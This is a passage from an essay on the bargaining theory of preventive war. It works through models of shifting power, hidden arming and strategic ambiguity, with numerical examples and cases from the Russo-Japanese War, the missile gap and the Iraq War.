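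The political scientist Brandon Yoder makes a similar distinction about states' goals in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026). He argues that a state tries to look friendly when a suspicious rival could protect itself by taking costly action against it. If the rival has no such option, the state does better to look determined. He sees this change in China's foreign policy. While China was weaker, it played down its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea, under the slogan "hide capabilities and bide time". As its rise slowed and American suspicion hardened, it began to advertise its willingness to fight over them.

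A state that wants to deter an attack may also hide its strength in case deterrence fails. In the autumn of 1950, China threatened to enter the Korean War if American forces advanced into North Korea, but it concealed the troops that would have made the threat believable. It moved more than 300,000 soldiers into Korea, with orders to camouflage themselves, their animals and their equipment by day. American commanders thought at most about 70,000 Chinese soldiers were there. On 24 November, General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive meant to finish the war by Christmas, and a Chinese counter-attack defeated it.

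*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) explains this behaviour with a model in which a state that may be strong or weak makes a demand of its rival. If the rival rejects the demand, it can mobilise extra forces before the war begins. Suppose that a strong state would win with probability 0.7 against an unprepared rival and 0.5 against a mobilised one, while a weak state would win with probability 0.3 or 0.25. If mobilising costs the rival 0.125, it is worthwhile only when the rival thinks the state is more likely to be strong than weak. A strong state that looks weak therefore has a much better chance of winning any war that follows. In the model, strong states sometimes make the same modest demand that a weak state would, accepting a poorer settlement if the rival agrees and gaining the advantage of surprise if it doesn't.

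Slantchev shows that a strong state may choose not to signal its strength even when it could, which makes a rival's silence hard to interpret. The American government reasoned that China would have made obvious preparations if it seriously meant to fight, and took their absence as evidence that the risk was small.

Fearon suggested that a rising state may seek a fight to show that it is stronger than others realise, and that a state in apparent decline may fight to show that it is less weak than it seems. War would be a very destructive way to show this, but it would provide evidence that an announcement could not.

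### When fighting reveals a larger threat

Learning about an opponent can lead to war, as Powell noted of Britain in 1939, and it can also prolong one. Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, showed that it can prolong war using a model that combines private information with shifting power. A state may discover through fighting that its opponent will become unacceptably strong if it survives, which gives the state less reason to settle.

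The two-period example shows how this could happen. Suppose that when a clash begins, the declining state puts the probability of a large shift at 0.25, which is low enough for a settlement. The rival then fights unexpectedly well, which a dangerous rival is twice as likely to do as a harmless one. The probability of a large shift rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4. This is above one third, so no division of today's prize is now enough, and the declining state keeps fighting to remove the threat.

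The longer wars of this kind last, the less likely they may be to end in a settlement. A state's aims can also grow as it becomes more certain of the danger, so it may begin by fighting over a province and end by demanding that the enemy disarm. In the model, ignorance can start a war that the commitment problem then prolongs. A historian who finds that a government became better informed during a war and still refused to settle therefore can't conclude from this alone that ignorance played no part.

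A rising state can use negotiation to gain time before a war. Dong's essays include a model of a rising state that wants the talks to last until it is stronger and disguises its stalling as ordinary delay. Negotiations between governments are often slow for innocent reasons, such as ministers disagreeing, ambassadors waiting for instructions, or parliaments going into recess, so the declining state can't tell from a late answer alone whether its rival is stalling.

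Stalling is harder to detect when honest states are often slow to answer too. Suppose, hypothetically, that one rising state in four is stalling and that stalling states always answer late. If honest states answer late 40 per cent of the time, a late answer raises the probability of stalling from 25 to about 45 per cent. If honest states are late only 10 per cent of the time, it rises to about 77 per cent. A rising state with a disorganised foreign ministry can therefore stall more easily without being caught, but it is also more likely to alarm its rival by accident. A declining state that knows it is losing strength every month may have to act before it can be sure why the rising state is slow.

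### Uncertainty about intentions

The declining state may instead know exactly how strong its rival will become but be unsure how the rival will behave. Suppose both states know that p will be 0.2. A restrained rising state would still leave its rival 0.4 of the prize tomorrow, while an aggressive one would leave only the 0.1 needed to prevent a war. Peace is then worth at most 1.4 to the declining state if the rising state is restrained and 1.1 if it is aggressive. The declining state stays at peace only if it thinks the probability of restraint is at least two thirds.

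The arithmetic is the same as for the size of the shift, because a state that grows powerful but shows restraint leaves its rival the same share as a harmless one. But the evidence is different, because a missile site can be photographed, whereas a plan to exploit future power may exist only in a few people's minds, or not exist yet. A government may sincerely intend restraint and then lose an election, or change its mind once it has the power to take more. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They also point out that the rival need not be fully reassured, since it refrains from attacking once its confidence passes the threshold. In the example, raising its estimate of the probability of restraint from 60 to 70 per cent would be enough.

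Good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions while a state is rising. A hostile state also has reason to cooperate while it is weak, because revealing its aims would provoke opposition and put its future power at risk. Yoder argues that this is why American observers found China's cooperation in the early 2000s so hard to interpret. A friendly state may also be unwilling to send a stronger signal. If it gives up weapons to reassure one neighbour, it becomes less safe from the others, so it may choose a smaller gesture that a hostile state can copy.

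Unfriendly behaviour can also be hard to interpret. China might want control of the South China Sea for its natural resources, for national identity, for regional military advantage or to control shipping. The United States has much less reason to worry about the first two motives than about the last two. A hostile rising state would claim whichever motive its rival found least threatening, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion as the reunification of Germans.

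In Yoder's account, reassurance is still possible. A declining state can hedge by containing the rising state to a limited degree, however the rising state behaves. This reduces the reward for pretending to be friendly. Every hostile state would cooperate if doing so brought complete acceptance, but some will stop pretending if they expect to face some opposition anyway. The states that continue to cooperate are therefore more likely to be sincere.

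For example, suppose half of all rising states are hostile. If they all cooperate, the probability that a cooperating state is friendly stays at one half. If hedging leads three in five of the hostile states to show their aims, the cooperative group contains five friendly states for every two hostile ones, and that probability rises to about 71 per cent. This would be enough to keep the peace in the previous example. The reassurance is only partial, because two in seven of the cooperating states are still hostile. The friendly ones also have to put up with containment they did nothing to deserve.

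A declining state can also learn about a rising state's aims by withdrawing from a region. In the model in Yoder (2019), *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, withdrawal removes the constraints on the rising state there. A hostile rising state is then tempted to change the regional order, and doing so reveals its aims while the wider balance of power still favours the declining state. Withdrawal is useful only if the declining state values the information more than the region and could bear the consequences of being wrong.

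### The Russo-Japanese War

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Fearon's example of private information, the declining state, Japan, knew more than Russia did about Japan's present strength. Russia was building a railway across Siberia, had leased the naval base of Port Arthur from China in 1898, and had troops in Manchuria. As its connections to the region improved, Russia would be able to use more of its much larger army against Japan.

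Russia had few secrets about the size of the coming shift, since anyone could follow the progress of the Trans-Siberian Railway, which was still single-track and incomplete around Lake Baikal. Russia's intentions were much less clear, and its own officials disagreed about how far to expand. Japan offered to recognise Russian dominance in Manchuria if Russia recognised Japan's claim to Korea, but it could not know whether Russia would respect such a bargain once the railway was complete.

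The talks were slow enough to raise the problem in Dong's model. Japan made its last proposal on 13 January 1904 and had received no formal reply by 4 February, when its leaders decided on war. Russia might have been stalling while it sent reinforcements, or the delay might have come from its badly organised government, in which the tsar had divided responsibility for the Far East between the foreign ministry and a viceroy in the region. Japan's leaders would have found it hard to tell which.

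In *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905*, Streich and Levy (2014) put more emphasis than Fearon did on the expected growth of Russian power and Russia's inability to promise restraint. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked immediately, which supports their view because it implies that he expected waiting to make things worse. But the Japanese navy asked for two more weeks to improve its chances at sea, which suggests that a short delay was not disastrous in every respect.

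In the two-period example, the shift alone would not have caused this war, because Japan had only an even chance of winning and nine tenths of today's prize would have satisfied it. But suppose Russian leaders thought Japan had only a one-in-ten chance. They would have calculated the value of war to Japan as 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, and concluded that a tenth of today's prize was enough to satisfy it. The coming shift increased the share Japan needed to keep the peace, while Russia's ignorance of Japanese strength kept its offer low.

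This fits the record of the negotiations. The tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which they saw as a diversion from more important places. They refused to make large concessions because they believed Japan would have to settle for less, and most European observers shared their view of the military balance. The main exception was Britain, Japan's ally since 1902. Britain's better estimate suggests that Russia could have known more, though Japan had good reason to share information with Britain that it would never share with Russia.

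The example does not settle the disagreement between Fearon on one side and Streich and Levy on the other, because a much smaller shift can cause war in Powell's version with no last period, and Japanese leaders may well have feared a shift of that size. The case is better evidence that the two problems can reinforce each other than that either was sufficient. It also shows that the better-informed side can be the one that attacks, since Russia misjudged the balance and Japan, which understood it better, started the war.

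### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could carry nuclear weapons from one country to the other. The belief took hold after the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed how powerful Soviet rockets were. American intelligence agencies issued joint forecasts in secret papers called National Intelligence Estimates, and the number of Soviet missiles they predicted rose quickly. Some figures circulating outside the agencies were even higher.

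| Forecast | Date | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Estimate | December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| National Intelligence Estimate | August 1958 | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist | October 1959 | As many as 1,500 by 1963 |
| US Air Force representatives | January 1960 | Possibly more than 800 by 1963 |
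| National Intelligence Estimate | September 1961 | No more than 25, with no increase soon |

At the height of the scare, the Soviet Union had four missiles, including prototypes. Satellite photographs later showed that it had 10 operational missiles, about a fiftieth of the 500 forecast, when the United States had 57.

The Soviet Union had private information about the size of the shift and chose to exaggerate it. In December 1958, it announced that it was mass-producing these missiles, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that they were coming off the assembly line "like sausages". This is the opposite of what the harmless state in the two-period example would do. The R-7 missile could take up to 20 hours to prepare for launch and was easy to bomb in the meantime, so the Soviet Union had reason to avoid alarming anyone. It presumably judged that an American attack was unlikely and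 that a reputation for strength would help it in disputes with the West. President Dwight Eisenhower had publicly dismissed the idea of preventive war in 1954, which made the bluff safer.

The error did not lead to war, partly because the people who would have ordered an attack did not share the public's beliefs. From 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union, and the photographs showed no sign of a large missile force. Eisenhower did not publish this evidence because the flights were secret and violated Soviet airspace. Critics could argue that the missiles were in places the planes had not photographed. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign and kept raising it after officials briefed him on the evidence.

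The cost of war also mattered. In the two-period example, a cost of 0.4 to each side rules out preventive war, and a nuclear war would probably have cost the United States more than that, relative to what it could gain. Even a government that believed the forecast of 500 missiles could build more of its own, which was safer than attacking. The United States built more, and Lyndon Johnson later admitted, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

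New evidence then arrived before the supposed shift was complete. Corona satellites could photograph much more of the Soviet Union than the U-2, and they found none of the large launch sites that the forecasts implied. Robert McNamara believed in the gap when he became Kennedy's defence secretary in January 1961. He examined the photographs himself and said within weeks that there was no evidence of a large Soviet building effort.

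The case shows that a very large overestimate of a rival's strength can last for years without causing a war. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the leaders themselves are badly mistaken, because Eisenhower had reason to doubt the highest figures throughout. It also offers little evidence about rivals that could be stopped with smaller losses, since the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons and bombers when the scare began.

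## When arming itself is hidden

During the missile gap, American leaders knew that the Soviet Union was building missiles but not how many. In other cases, a declining state may be unable to tell whether its rival has a weapons programme at all. Arming is hidden when the declining state may fail to detect it before the weapons are ready. This creates the danger of a mistaken preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival that was not arming.

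### The order of moves

In the model in Debs and Monteiro's *Known Unknowns*, the rising state first decides whether to arm, at a cost k. If it does, the declining state receives a signal with probability p_s. There are no false alarms. The declining state then either attacks, which stops any programme, or offers a share of the prize. Its rival can accept the offer or fight. If neither side fights, any new weapons are ready in the next period, which shifts the balance of power and lets the rising state obtain a larger share.

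Whether this leads to war depends partly on the effect of arming, E, and the cost of preventive war, C:

E = δ × [w_T(1) − w_T(0)]

C = 1 − w_T(0) − w_D(0)

Before any arming, war is worth w_T(0) to the rising state (T, for target) and w_D(0) to the declining state (D, for deterrer). After arming, it is worth w_T(1) to the rising state. The discount factor, δ, is the weight the states give to the future. E is therefore the rising state's gain from having the weapons, and C is the two states' combined loss from fighting.

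If k is larger than E, the weapons aren't worth buying. If C is larger than E, the declining state would rather live with an armed rival than fight, so the rising state arms in peace. War is possible only when E is larger than both. Even then, there is no war if the declining state is certain to detect arming. The rising state knows it would be attacked, so it doesn't arm, and its rival has no reason to attack.

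Debs and Monteiro's main theorem is that a shift a state chooses by arming can lead to war only if the arming may go undetected, however large the shift would be. In the earlier two-period example, by contrast, a large shift that both sides foresaw was enough to cause war, because the rising state could not prevent the shift. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the commitment problem and the information problem can't be separated when a state chooses whether to arm, because its inability to commit to not arming is dangerous only if it might arm undetected.

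The theorem assumes that a government detects a weapons programme early enough for an attack to work. This assumption fails if the government finds the programme only after the weapons are ready. A government that knows of a programme but not its progress has a different problem, because it does not know when the weapons will be ready.

### A worked example

Suppose war is worth 0.2 to the rising state before it arms and 0.6 afterwards, and war now is worth 0.6 to the declining state. Let δ be 0.9 and k be 0.1. We can treat all these amounts as long-run averages, in which the time before the weapons are ready has a weight of 0.1 and all later time has a weight of 0.9. Then E is 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.36 and C is 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2. War is possible because E is larger than both C and k.

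If the declining state attacks only when it detects arming, its rival arms undetected with probability 1 − p_s. The expected gain from arming is then 0.36 × (1 − p_s). Since arming costs 0.1, it is worthwhile only if p_s is below 1 − 0.1/0.36, or about 0.72. Peace is certain when p_s is above that value.

Below it, neither state can follow a predictable policy. If the rising state always armed, its rival would always attack, and arming would be a waste. If it never armed, its rival would never attack, and arming would be safe. In equilibrium, each therefore acts unpredictably, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two choices:

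Probability of arming = C / [E(1 − p_s) + C × p_s]

Probability of attacking without a signal = 1 − k / [E(1 − p_s)]

When p_s is 0.5, the first formula gives 0.2/0.28 = 0.71 and the second gives 1 − 0.1/0.18 = 0.44. In about 36 per cent of cases, the declining state detects arming and attacks. In the other 64 per cent it sees nothing but attacks 44 per cent of the time, which adds 29 percentage points and brings the total chance of war to about 64 per cent. In about 13 per cent of all cases, the declining state attacks a rival that wasn't arming, so a fifth of the wars are mistaken.

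| Chance of detecting arming (p_s) | Chance of arming | Chance of attack without a signal | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 72% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 64% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 60% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0% | No wars |

As detection improves, mistaken wars almost disappear well before war as a whole does. The chance of war falls only from 72 to 59 per cent as detection rises from 0 to 0.72, and then it drops to zero.

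As detection improves, the rising state arms more often, until detection reaches the threshold where the risk of being seen outweighs the gain. Better detection makes the absence of a signal more reassuring, so the declining state attacks less often when it sees nothing, which makes undetected arming safer.

Debs and Monteiro conclude that war becomes more likely as states grow less certain of detecting arming, and the example is consistent with this. They also write that inspections prevent arming if they are "sufficiently informative". That qualifier is important, because improving detection from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example would bring more arming and barely less war. This result depends on the declining state attacking less often when it sees no arming, as its intelligence improves. If it kept attacking at the old rate, better detection would discourage arming at once.

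Below the threshold, the two states get average payoffs of 0.6 and 0.2, the same as they would get from war, so they lose everything that peace could have saved them. Together, they end up with 0.2 less than the full value of 1. When p_s is 0.5, they lose about 0.13 of that to fighting and spend about 0.07 on arms.

### Attacking on weak suspicion

When the declining state in the example sees no signal of arming, it attacks only if the chance that its rival is arming is at least C/E = 0.2/0.36, or 56 per cent. In equilibrium, the chance is exactly 56 per cent, so 44 per cent of attacks without a signal hit a state that wasn't arming.

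If the cost of war fell to 0.1, a 28 per cent suspicion of arming would be enough to make an attack worthwhile, and 72 per cent of such attacks would be mistaken. An attack that stopped the programme only four times in five would be worthwhile only if the chance of arming were at least 69 per cent, and 31 per cent of attacks without a signal would then be mistaken. More effective preventive wars are more often mistaken because a state will start them on weaker evidence. The same reasoning applies to a limited strike, which is tempting because of its low cost but may also be less likely to work.

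Debs and Monteiro also maintain that war becomes more likely as its cost falls relative to the shift it would prevent. In the example, this is true when the cost falls from above 0.36 to just below it, because preventive war then becomes worthwhile. But if the cost keeps falling and p_s is 0.5, the chance of war declines from about 72 per cent to 64 per cent at a cost of 0.2, and to 57 per cent at a cost of 0.1, because the rising state arms less often. The share of wars that are mistaken rises as the cost falls.

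### Buying restraint

The political scientist William Spaniel objected that states could bargain over the weapons programme itself, as Chadefaux had argued for power in general. A declining state could give its rival nearly as much as the weapons would bring, so that building them would no longer be worth the cost. Spaniel pointed out that such a deal can hold even if the declining state has no way to see whether its rival is arming.

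Suppose the rising state can arm in any period and nobody can detect it. To make arming pointless, the declining state would have to give it about 0.49 of the prize in every period. That would leave the declining state 0.51, less than the 0.6 it can get from war, so it would rather fight. But if inspectors closed the cheapest sites, raising the cost of arming from 0.1 to 0.18, a share of 0.4 would be enough, and the declining state would keep 0.6, the same as it gets from war. In Spaniel's view, this is why inspections matter, even if they can't prove that a state isn't arming.

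If arming might be detected, the declining state can offer the rising state much less in return for not arming. With p_s at 0.5 and the original cost of 0.1, it could secure restraint by giving the rising state about 0.28 of the prize, keeping 0.72, and attacking whenever it detected arming. Both states would do better than in the worked example, where the chance of war was 64 per cent. The rising state would have to believe that it would keep receiving its share, and the declining state would have to be willing to reward a rival it suspected. Debs and Monteiro welcomed work on bargains of this kind. In cases where governments could have made such a bargain, hidden arming alone doesn't explain why they fought.

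### Ambiguity by choice

In the worked example, a rising state that isn't arming gains nothing by proving it. Its rival never offers more than 0.2, which is also what the rising state would get from war. A real government usually has much more to lose from an invasion, so its failure to prove that it isn't arming needs another explanation.

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that can invest in advanced weapons, though the investment may fail. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Unless it admits them, a big power must decide whether to attack without knowing whether the small power has the weapons. Some big powers would attack in any case and some never would. Others, the opportunists, would attack only if the small power were unarmed.

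Suppose an opportunist would gain 0.3 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 0.5 by attacking an armed one. It attacks only if the chance that the state is armed is below 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent. If that chance is 40 per cent, an unarmed state is safe as long as it keeps its secret, but inspectors who revealed that it was unarmed would provoke an attack.

Full disclosure gives the small power a strong reason to arm. In Baliga and Sjöström's main case, the small power always invests in weapons if the big power will learn the result. If it can refuse inspections, it may invest less often, because doubt about whether it is armed already gives it some protection. When weapons are expensive enough, ambiguity reduces arming so much that every kind of big power prefers ambiguity to full disclosure. Inspections would be harmless if the big power could credibly promise not to attack a state found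 to be unarmed, but it can't.

This seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro, for whom uncertainty about arming causes war, but the attackers in the two models have different motives. Debs and Monteiro's declining state wants to attack a rival that is building weapons but doesn't have them yet, whereas Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist wants to attack one that has no weapons and never will. The attackers also risk different mistakes. Ambiguity can lead the opportunist to attack a state that turns out to be armed, whereas a mistaken preventive war is an attack on a state that wasn't arming.

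A government may face one adversary that would attack if it were weak and another that would attack if it were developing a strong military. In a later model of this situation, *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, the government's best policy can be to remain ambiguous about its military capacity, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is, though it then has to accept some risk from each.

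Saddam Hussein's Iraq may have been in this position, with Iran next door and the United States further away. When Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, he rejected a suggestion that the government remove all doubt about it. Baliga and Sjöström report that he thought removing the doubt would embolden his enemies to attack.

### Iraq and North Korea

The United States invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, and it later became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to build them. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) treats this as a mistaken preventive war. The United States was far stronger than Iraq, but it was the declining state because it stood to lose much of its power over Iraq. A nuclear-armed Saddam would have been safe from any attempt to remove him. The 1991 war suggested that the United States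 would lose less by invading.

They explain the timing by the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks made American leaders less confident that their intelligence agencies would detect threats in time, which corresponds to a lower p_s. American leaders also became more afraid that Iraq would give a bomb to terrorists, which raised the perceived effect of Iraqi arming. In the worked example, a drop in p_s from 0.75 to 0.7 raises the chance of war from zero to 60 per cent, so a modest loss of confidence could have had a large effect. This sensitivity also makes the theory easy to fit to events, because nobody can measure p_s to within a few points.

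In September 2002, Iraq agreed to admit United Nations inspectors for the first time in nearly four years. The inspections produced ambiguous results, but the American government wanted incontrovertible proof of disarmament. Debs and Monteiro connect this demand with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which treated an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. In the model, a 1 per cent suspicion would justify an attack if the effect of arming were a hundred times the cost of war, although 99 in 100 attacks on that level of suspicion would be mistaken. But the model doesn't support treating 1 per cent as certainty, because a government that did so would attack even when the effect of arming was only slightly larger than the cost of war.

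Iraq also differs from the model. In the model, a mistaken war follows the absence of a signal, because a state that isn't arming never produces one. In Iraq's case, American intelligence agencies believed they had positive evidence. Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, quotes their estimate of October 2002, in which they judged that Iraq had continued its programmes and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. False alarms like this are another way a mistaken war can start. Fuhrmann also describes the opposite error. According to an American State Department telegram of July 1972, India had no plans to develop nuclear weapons, but preparations for a test were already under way, and India exploded a nuclear device two years later.

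North Korea, by contrast, did have a nuclear weapons programme, and the United States didn't invade. Debs and Monteiro attribute the difference to the cost of war. Even before it had a bomb, North Korea could do enormous damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. The United States therefore already had few military options there, so a bomb would change less. If the cost of war in the worked example were 0.4 instead of 0.2, it would exceed the effect of arming, and the rising state would arm openly and its rival would let it.

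This explains how the United States could attack Iraq, which had no programme, and spare North Korea, which had one. That would be very odd if suspicion alone decided the matter. But Debs and Monteiro judged the costs and effects after they knew which country the United States had invaded. The contrast was also less clear at the time, because the United States had been willing to run some risk of war over North Korea's programme in the 1990s.

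The theory does less well on a case assessed in advance. In the same 2013 piece, Debs and Monteiro advised against attacking Iran, because even a limited strike would be costly and Iran's programme would probably continue afterwards. The United States has since fought a war with Iran, which War on the Rocks has covered. This shows that the model's predictions depend heavily on whose estimates one uses. It doesn't refute the model, since circumstances and estimates can change.

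### Reasonable error and bias

The political scientist David Lake accepted much of this account but denied that rational governments would have gone to war as Washington and Baghdad did. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), he argued that their failures of information were "of their own making", because each government had deluded itself. Lake called for a new theory of war that takes account of how leaders actually think. He didn't abandon bargaining theory, though, and Lake and Wan still describe war as a failure of bargaining.

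In his reply to Debs and Monteiro on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Lake questioned whether there had been any uncertainty. By his account, everyone in the American government was completely convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons. A government that is certain behaves as though it had full information, even if the information is false, and under full information the theorem predicts that Iraq would have given in and there would have been no war. Lake thought that Saddam held out because he was also addressing Iran and a potentially rebellious Shia majority at home, two audiences that a two-player model leaves out.

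Lake also complained that the American government, in judging the cost of the war, defined success as removing Saddam and gave little thought to the anarchy that might follow or the expense of governing the country. Lake suspected that this was deliberate, since a realistic estimate would have reduced public support for the war. In the worked example, suppose the true cost of war is 0.4 but the government believes it is 0.2. It will attack whenever its suspicion exceeds 56 per cent, although at the true cost no level of suspicion would justify war.

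Debs and Monteiro replied that American officials' problem was that they didn't know whether Iraq was arming, and couldn't be certain of catching it in time if it tried later. They agreed that the Bush administration was biased and set an exceptionally high standard of proof, but said the war could have happened without these factors. Many people outside the administration supported it too. Saddam also had a plan of sorts, since he hoped that France or Russia would prevent an invasion, or that casualties would turn the American public against it.

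This reply shows that a rational government might have invaded but not, as Lake pointed out, that this government invaded for rational reasons. A cause can also matter without being necessary. If either fear of hidden arming or self-delusion would have been enough to start the war, showing that one could have started it doesn't rule out the other.

We can distinguish a reasonable error from a biased one by looking at how the government formed its belief. A reasonable belief follows from the evidence and changes with it, but may still be false. In the worked example, a declining state that attacks without a signal is wrong 44 per cent of the time, although its estimate of the odds is exactly right. A belief is biased if the government would have held it whatever the evidence, or reached it by ignoring evidence it disliked. We can't tell from the outcome of a single war which kind of belief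 lay behind it.

A better test of bias is how a government responds to inspections. Suppose it begins 90 per cent sure that its rival is arming, and that inspectors would find a programme 80 per cent of the time if there were one. If they find nothing, its confidence should fall to 0.18/0.28, or 64 per cent. A second independent search that found nothing should reduce it to about 26 per cent. A biased government would remain 90 per cent sure after both. In the worked example, war is justified only above 56 per cent, so a reasonable government might invade after one clean inspection, though it would have good cause to wait for a second, which could remove the case for war.

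The last weeks before the invasion provide some evidence of this kind. By the middle of February 2003, about 100,000 American troops were in Kuwait, and Spaniel argues that Saddam then understood the threat and became more open with inspectors. Hans Blix, the chief United Nations inspector, later wrote that the Iraqis became "almost frantic" in supplying material and finding people to interview. The American government still went to war. Spaniel thinks this rules out imperfect information as the cause, because a government that lacked information would have gone back to negotiating.

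Debs and Monteiro answered that Blix wrote this later, in a memoir, and that his reports to the United Nations stayed ambiguous until the war began. They added that the fear of missing a later attempt might have been enough to cause war even if the United States had known that Iraq had no programme in March 2003. The point about the reports is fair. The second argument is harder to accept as a defence of the theory, because if it is right, no inspection of Iraq's present activities could have prevented the war. The inspectors' findings would have mattered only as a guide to how well they might detect a future programme.

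Fuhrmann studied countries with plants that can produce the material for a bomb. He found that rivals were significantly more likely to target such a country in military disputes if it was led by a former rebel. The country's public statements about wanting a bomb, its treaty commitments and its investment in nuclear energy made no measurable difference. This suggests that governments may judge a nuclear programme by the reputation of the country's leader. That could be reasonable, since former rebels may be more likely to want a bomb. But they may also get into more disputes for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, which would produce the same pattern.

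In the autumn of 2002, it was reasonable to suspect Iraq's government, which had hidden weapons before and had kept inspectors out for years. It is much harder to defend staying confident after the inspections, or failing to estimate what an occupation would cost. Debs and Monteiro's model can explain the suspicion, but it has to take the estimates of cost and effect as given, and Lake found the worst errors in those estimates.

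### Was containment too expensive?

The political scientist Andrew Coe argued in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012) that the Iraq War was caused by the expense of maintaining peace, not by uncertainty about weapons. Since 1991, the United States had contained Iraq through sanctions, inspections, air patrols and occasional air strikes. This kept Iraq from building a bomb, but it cost both countries a great deal and showed no sign of ending.

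If containment costs more than war, no division of what is left can satisfy both sides. In the worked example, war costs the two states 0.2 together. If containment cost them 0.15, they would be better off continuing it. If it cost 0.25, war would leave more to divide, and they would fight even if both knew that no weapons existed. A war with Iraq fought for this reason would not have been mistaken in Debs and Monteiro's sense, because learning the truth about Iraq's programmes would not have stopped it.

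Coe argues that the cost of containing Iraq rose during the 1990s while the expected cost of war fell. Sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis and lost international support. Iraq used its oil contracts to win over France, Russia and China, and its neighbours traded with it illegally. The Bush administration failed to get the United Nations Security Council to adopt tighter sanctions. Meanwhile, the Iraqi army decayed and American forces improved, so the United States could expect an easier war. It had also hoped that Iraqis would overthrow Saddam themselves, but by 1999 officials thought this very unlikely.

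Coe's case against uncertainty as the cause of the war starts from the fact that inspectors can look for weapons and laboratories. A state can't easily prove how determined it is, but Iraq could let inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe expected Saddam to do this once he believed the alternative was a war he was sure to lose. Wanting to keep Iran unsure about his weapons wouldn't have changed this, since Iran was a much weaker enemy than the United States. When American troops began to gather in the region, Saddam let the inspectors back in and cooperated more than he had for years.

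Coe thinks uncertainty also fails to explain when the war began. Inspectors caught Iraq with hidden weapons equipment more than once in the early 1990s, but the United States didn't invade, even though it had broad international support at the time. In 2002, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was still five to seven years from a nuclear weapon. Coe believes the attacks of September 2001 mattered mainly because they made the American public willing to accept a war that many officials already wanted. This would also explain why the administration, having already made its decision, paid so little attention to reassuring reports from inspectors.

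The estimates available before the war don't show whether containment was more expensive than war. Coe cites one set of calculations that put the future cost of containment at $300 billion to $700 billion and the cost of war at $100 billion to $870 billion. Another put the cost of war at $100 billion to $2 trillion. These ranges overlap so much that an official could have reasonably believed either option was cheaper. Coe interprets them as showing how widely expert opinion varied. The choice therefore depended on what those in power believed, which again raises Lake's question of how they came to believe it.

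Uncertainty also remains part of Coe's explanation. His model assumes that the United States can't watch Iraq perfectly and without cost. If it could, the threat of attack would deter Iraq from arming, and containment would be unnecessary. Coe also counts against containment the danger that terrorists might obtain Iraqi weapons, which would not have existed if everyone had known that Iraq had none. Debs and Monteiro's detection problem therefore helps explain why the United States was containing Iraq.

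The two accounts differ most clearly on what the United States would have done if inspectors had convinced it in March 2003 that Iraq had no programme and could not start one in secret. Debs and Monteiro's theory implies that it would have had no reason to attack. Coe thinks it would have attacked anyway, unless someone had also found a cheaper way to keep Iraq disarmed. He calls his evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, which is fair because the invasion ended the inspections before anyone could find out how the United States would have responded.

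## When nobody can say how soon the shift will come

Before the Iraq War, governments argued about whether a weapons programme existed. In other cases, everyone knows that a rival is working on a new weapon, but nobody knows when it will succeed. A technical problem may take engineers a month or five years to solve, and even their own government may not know which. A declining state can then attack now and accept the certain losses of war, or wait and risk being too late to stop the weapon.

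### A weapon that arrives by chance

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model two states that bargain over a prize that brings new benefits in every period. One state has a new weapon. In each period, its rival acquires the weapon with probability h, and if it does, the balance of power shifts permanently. As before, until then, the rival can offer at most the whole prize in each period.

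The state that has the weapon attacks if:

h × [δ/(1 − δ)] × (s − c) > 1 − w

Here s is how much a state's chance of winning falls once its rival has the weapon, w is what war is worth to that state in each period, c is the two states' combined cost of war in each period, and δ is again the weight that states give to the future. The left-hand side is the future loss the state expects from waiting one more period. The right-hand side is what it gives up today by fighting instead of taking the whole prize.

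Suppose that the state's chance of winning is 0.8 now and would be 0.4 after the shift, that war costs each side 0.1 per period, and that δ is 0.9. War is then worth 0.7, and the condition becomes 1.8h > 0.3. The state attacks if its rival has more than a one-in-six chance of acquiring the weapon in the next period. If the state's chance of winning would fall by 0.3 instead of 0.4, that threshold would double to one in three. If it would fall by 0.2 or less, the state would never attack, because the two sides' combined cost of war would be at least as large as the loss.

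To cause war, the shift must therefore be large and likely to come soon. It must also last, because the factor δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 here, adds up the declining state's losses over all future periods. A shift that another invention would soon cancel gives less reason to fight.

In Powell's model, war comes just before a large shift that everyone foresees. In Bas and Coe's model, a state may attack to prevent a shift that would not have come for decades, or may not yet have attacked when a large one arrives.

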